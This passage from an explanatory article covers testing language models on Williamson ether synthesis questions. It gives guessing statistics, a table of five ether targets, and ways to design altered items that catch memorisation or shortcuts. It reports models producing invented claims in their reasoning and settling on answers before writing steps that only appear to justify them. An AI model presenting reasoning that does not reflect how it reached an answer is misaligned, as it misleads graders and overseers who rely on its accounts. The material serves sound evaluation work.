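Guessing doesn't explain the 86.9% score either, because a model that worked out 30% of the questions and tossed a coin for the rest would score about 65%. The models must often have known the answer, or used a good shortcut, while filling in the steps badly. Still, the required steps helped. DeepSeek V3.2 got 63.7% right when it answered in its own way and 86.3% when it followed the template.

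Training can reduce the invented claims in a model's written reasoning. Li and colleagues trained Chem-R further, rewarding correct answers only when the reasoning contained no invented groups. The share of invented claims fell from 22.6% to 4.3% without a loss of accuracy. But the retrained model also wrote its complete answer in the reasoning more often (22% of cases, up from 14%). It may have learned to settle on a structure early and then describe it accurately, which would improve the explanation without improving the reasoning.

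### Five more ethers

Graders who can't inspect training data can still change a question and compare the answers. The ether example suits this well because the Williamson synthesis offers two pairings for every target, and often only one works. For phenyl ethyl ether, in which oxygen joins a benzene ring to an ethyl group, the halogen has to start on the ethyl group. SN2 can't happen at a carbon in a benzene ring because the oxygen would have to approach from inside the ring.

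The other targets below use several more groups. Propyl is a chain of three carbons, and octyl is a chain of eight. Benzyl is a benzene ring with a CH2 group that bonds to oxygen. Isopropyl and cyclohexyl both attach through a carbon bonded to two other carbons.

| Target | Group that should carry the halogen | What the reverse pairing mainly gives |
|---|---|---|
| tert-Butyl ethyl ether | Ethyl | Isobutene |
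| Phenyl ethyl ether | Ethyl | Little or no reaction |
| tert-Butyl octyl ether | Octyl | Isobutene |
| Benzyl isopropyl ether | Benzyl | Propene |
| Cyclohexyl propyl ether | Propyl | Cyclohexene |

A model that guesses has a 1 in 2 chance on each target and a 1 in 32 chance (about 3%) of getting all five right. But among 20 models that all guess, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is 1 − (31/32)²⁰, or 47%. With ten targets, that chance would be about 2%. A short set is also harsh on a model that is good but not perfect. If it picks the right pairing 80% of the time, it will get all five right only a third of the time.

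The choice of targets matters as much as the number. A model might have learned to put the halogen on the smaller group, which works for the ethyl and propyl ethers. It fails for the other two, where the halogen belongs on the larger group, which has eight carbons against four in one ether and seven against three in the other. Without those two targets, a model using this shortcut would get full marks.

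A model could still pass all five by applying the textbook rule to pair the more hindered alkoxide with the less hindered halide, as many chemists would. The rule fails for a sixth target, tert-butyl phenyl ether, because neither pairing works. Bromobenzene doesn't undergo SN2, and tert-butyl bromide would mostly eliminate to isobutene. A model that only applies the rule will choose one of the pairings anyway, while one that follows the mechanism should report that the Williamson synthesis fails here. It might then suggest phenol, isobutene and an acid, as in answer C, and warn that the tert-butyl group may attach to the ring instead of the oxygen.

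Graders can also ask why the alternative fails. The reasons differ across the set, so a memorised explanation of one case will be wrong for another. A model that says the reverse pairing gives an alkene in the phenyl case has probably carried over the tert-butyl explanation. Asking what the flask would contain is safer than asking only for a reason, because a chemist or a program can check "isobutene" more easily than a paragraph. The grader should put the same follow-up to every model, whether its first answer was right or wrong, since asking only after mistakes would reveal that the first answer was wrong.

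On a larger benchmark, each original question can have its own altered version. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 originals right but only 78 of the altered versions, going from right to wrong on 14 pairs and from wrong to right on 2. If the alterations made no difference, these 16 changes should split about evenly, and a split at least this lopsided in that direction would happen only about 0.2% of the time. The drop is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the altered questions may simply be harder. The organisers can check this by giving both versions to chemists who haven't seen either. If the chemists' scores also fall by about 12 points, the model's drop is weak evidence of memorisation. If they fall by only two or three, the model probably depended on the familiar wording or molecule.
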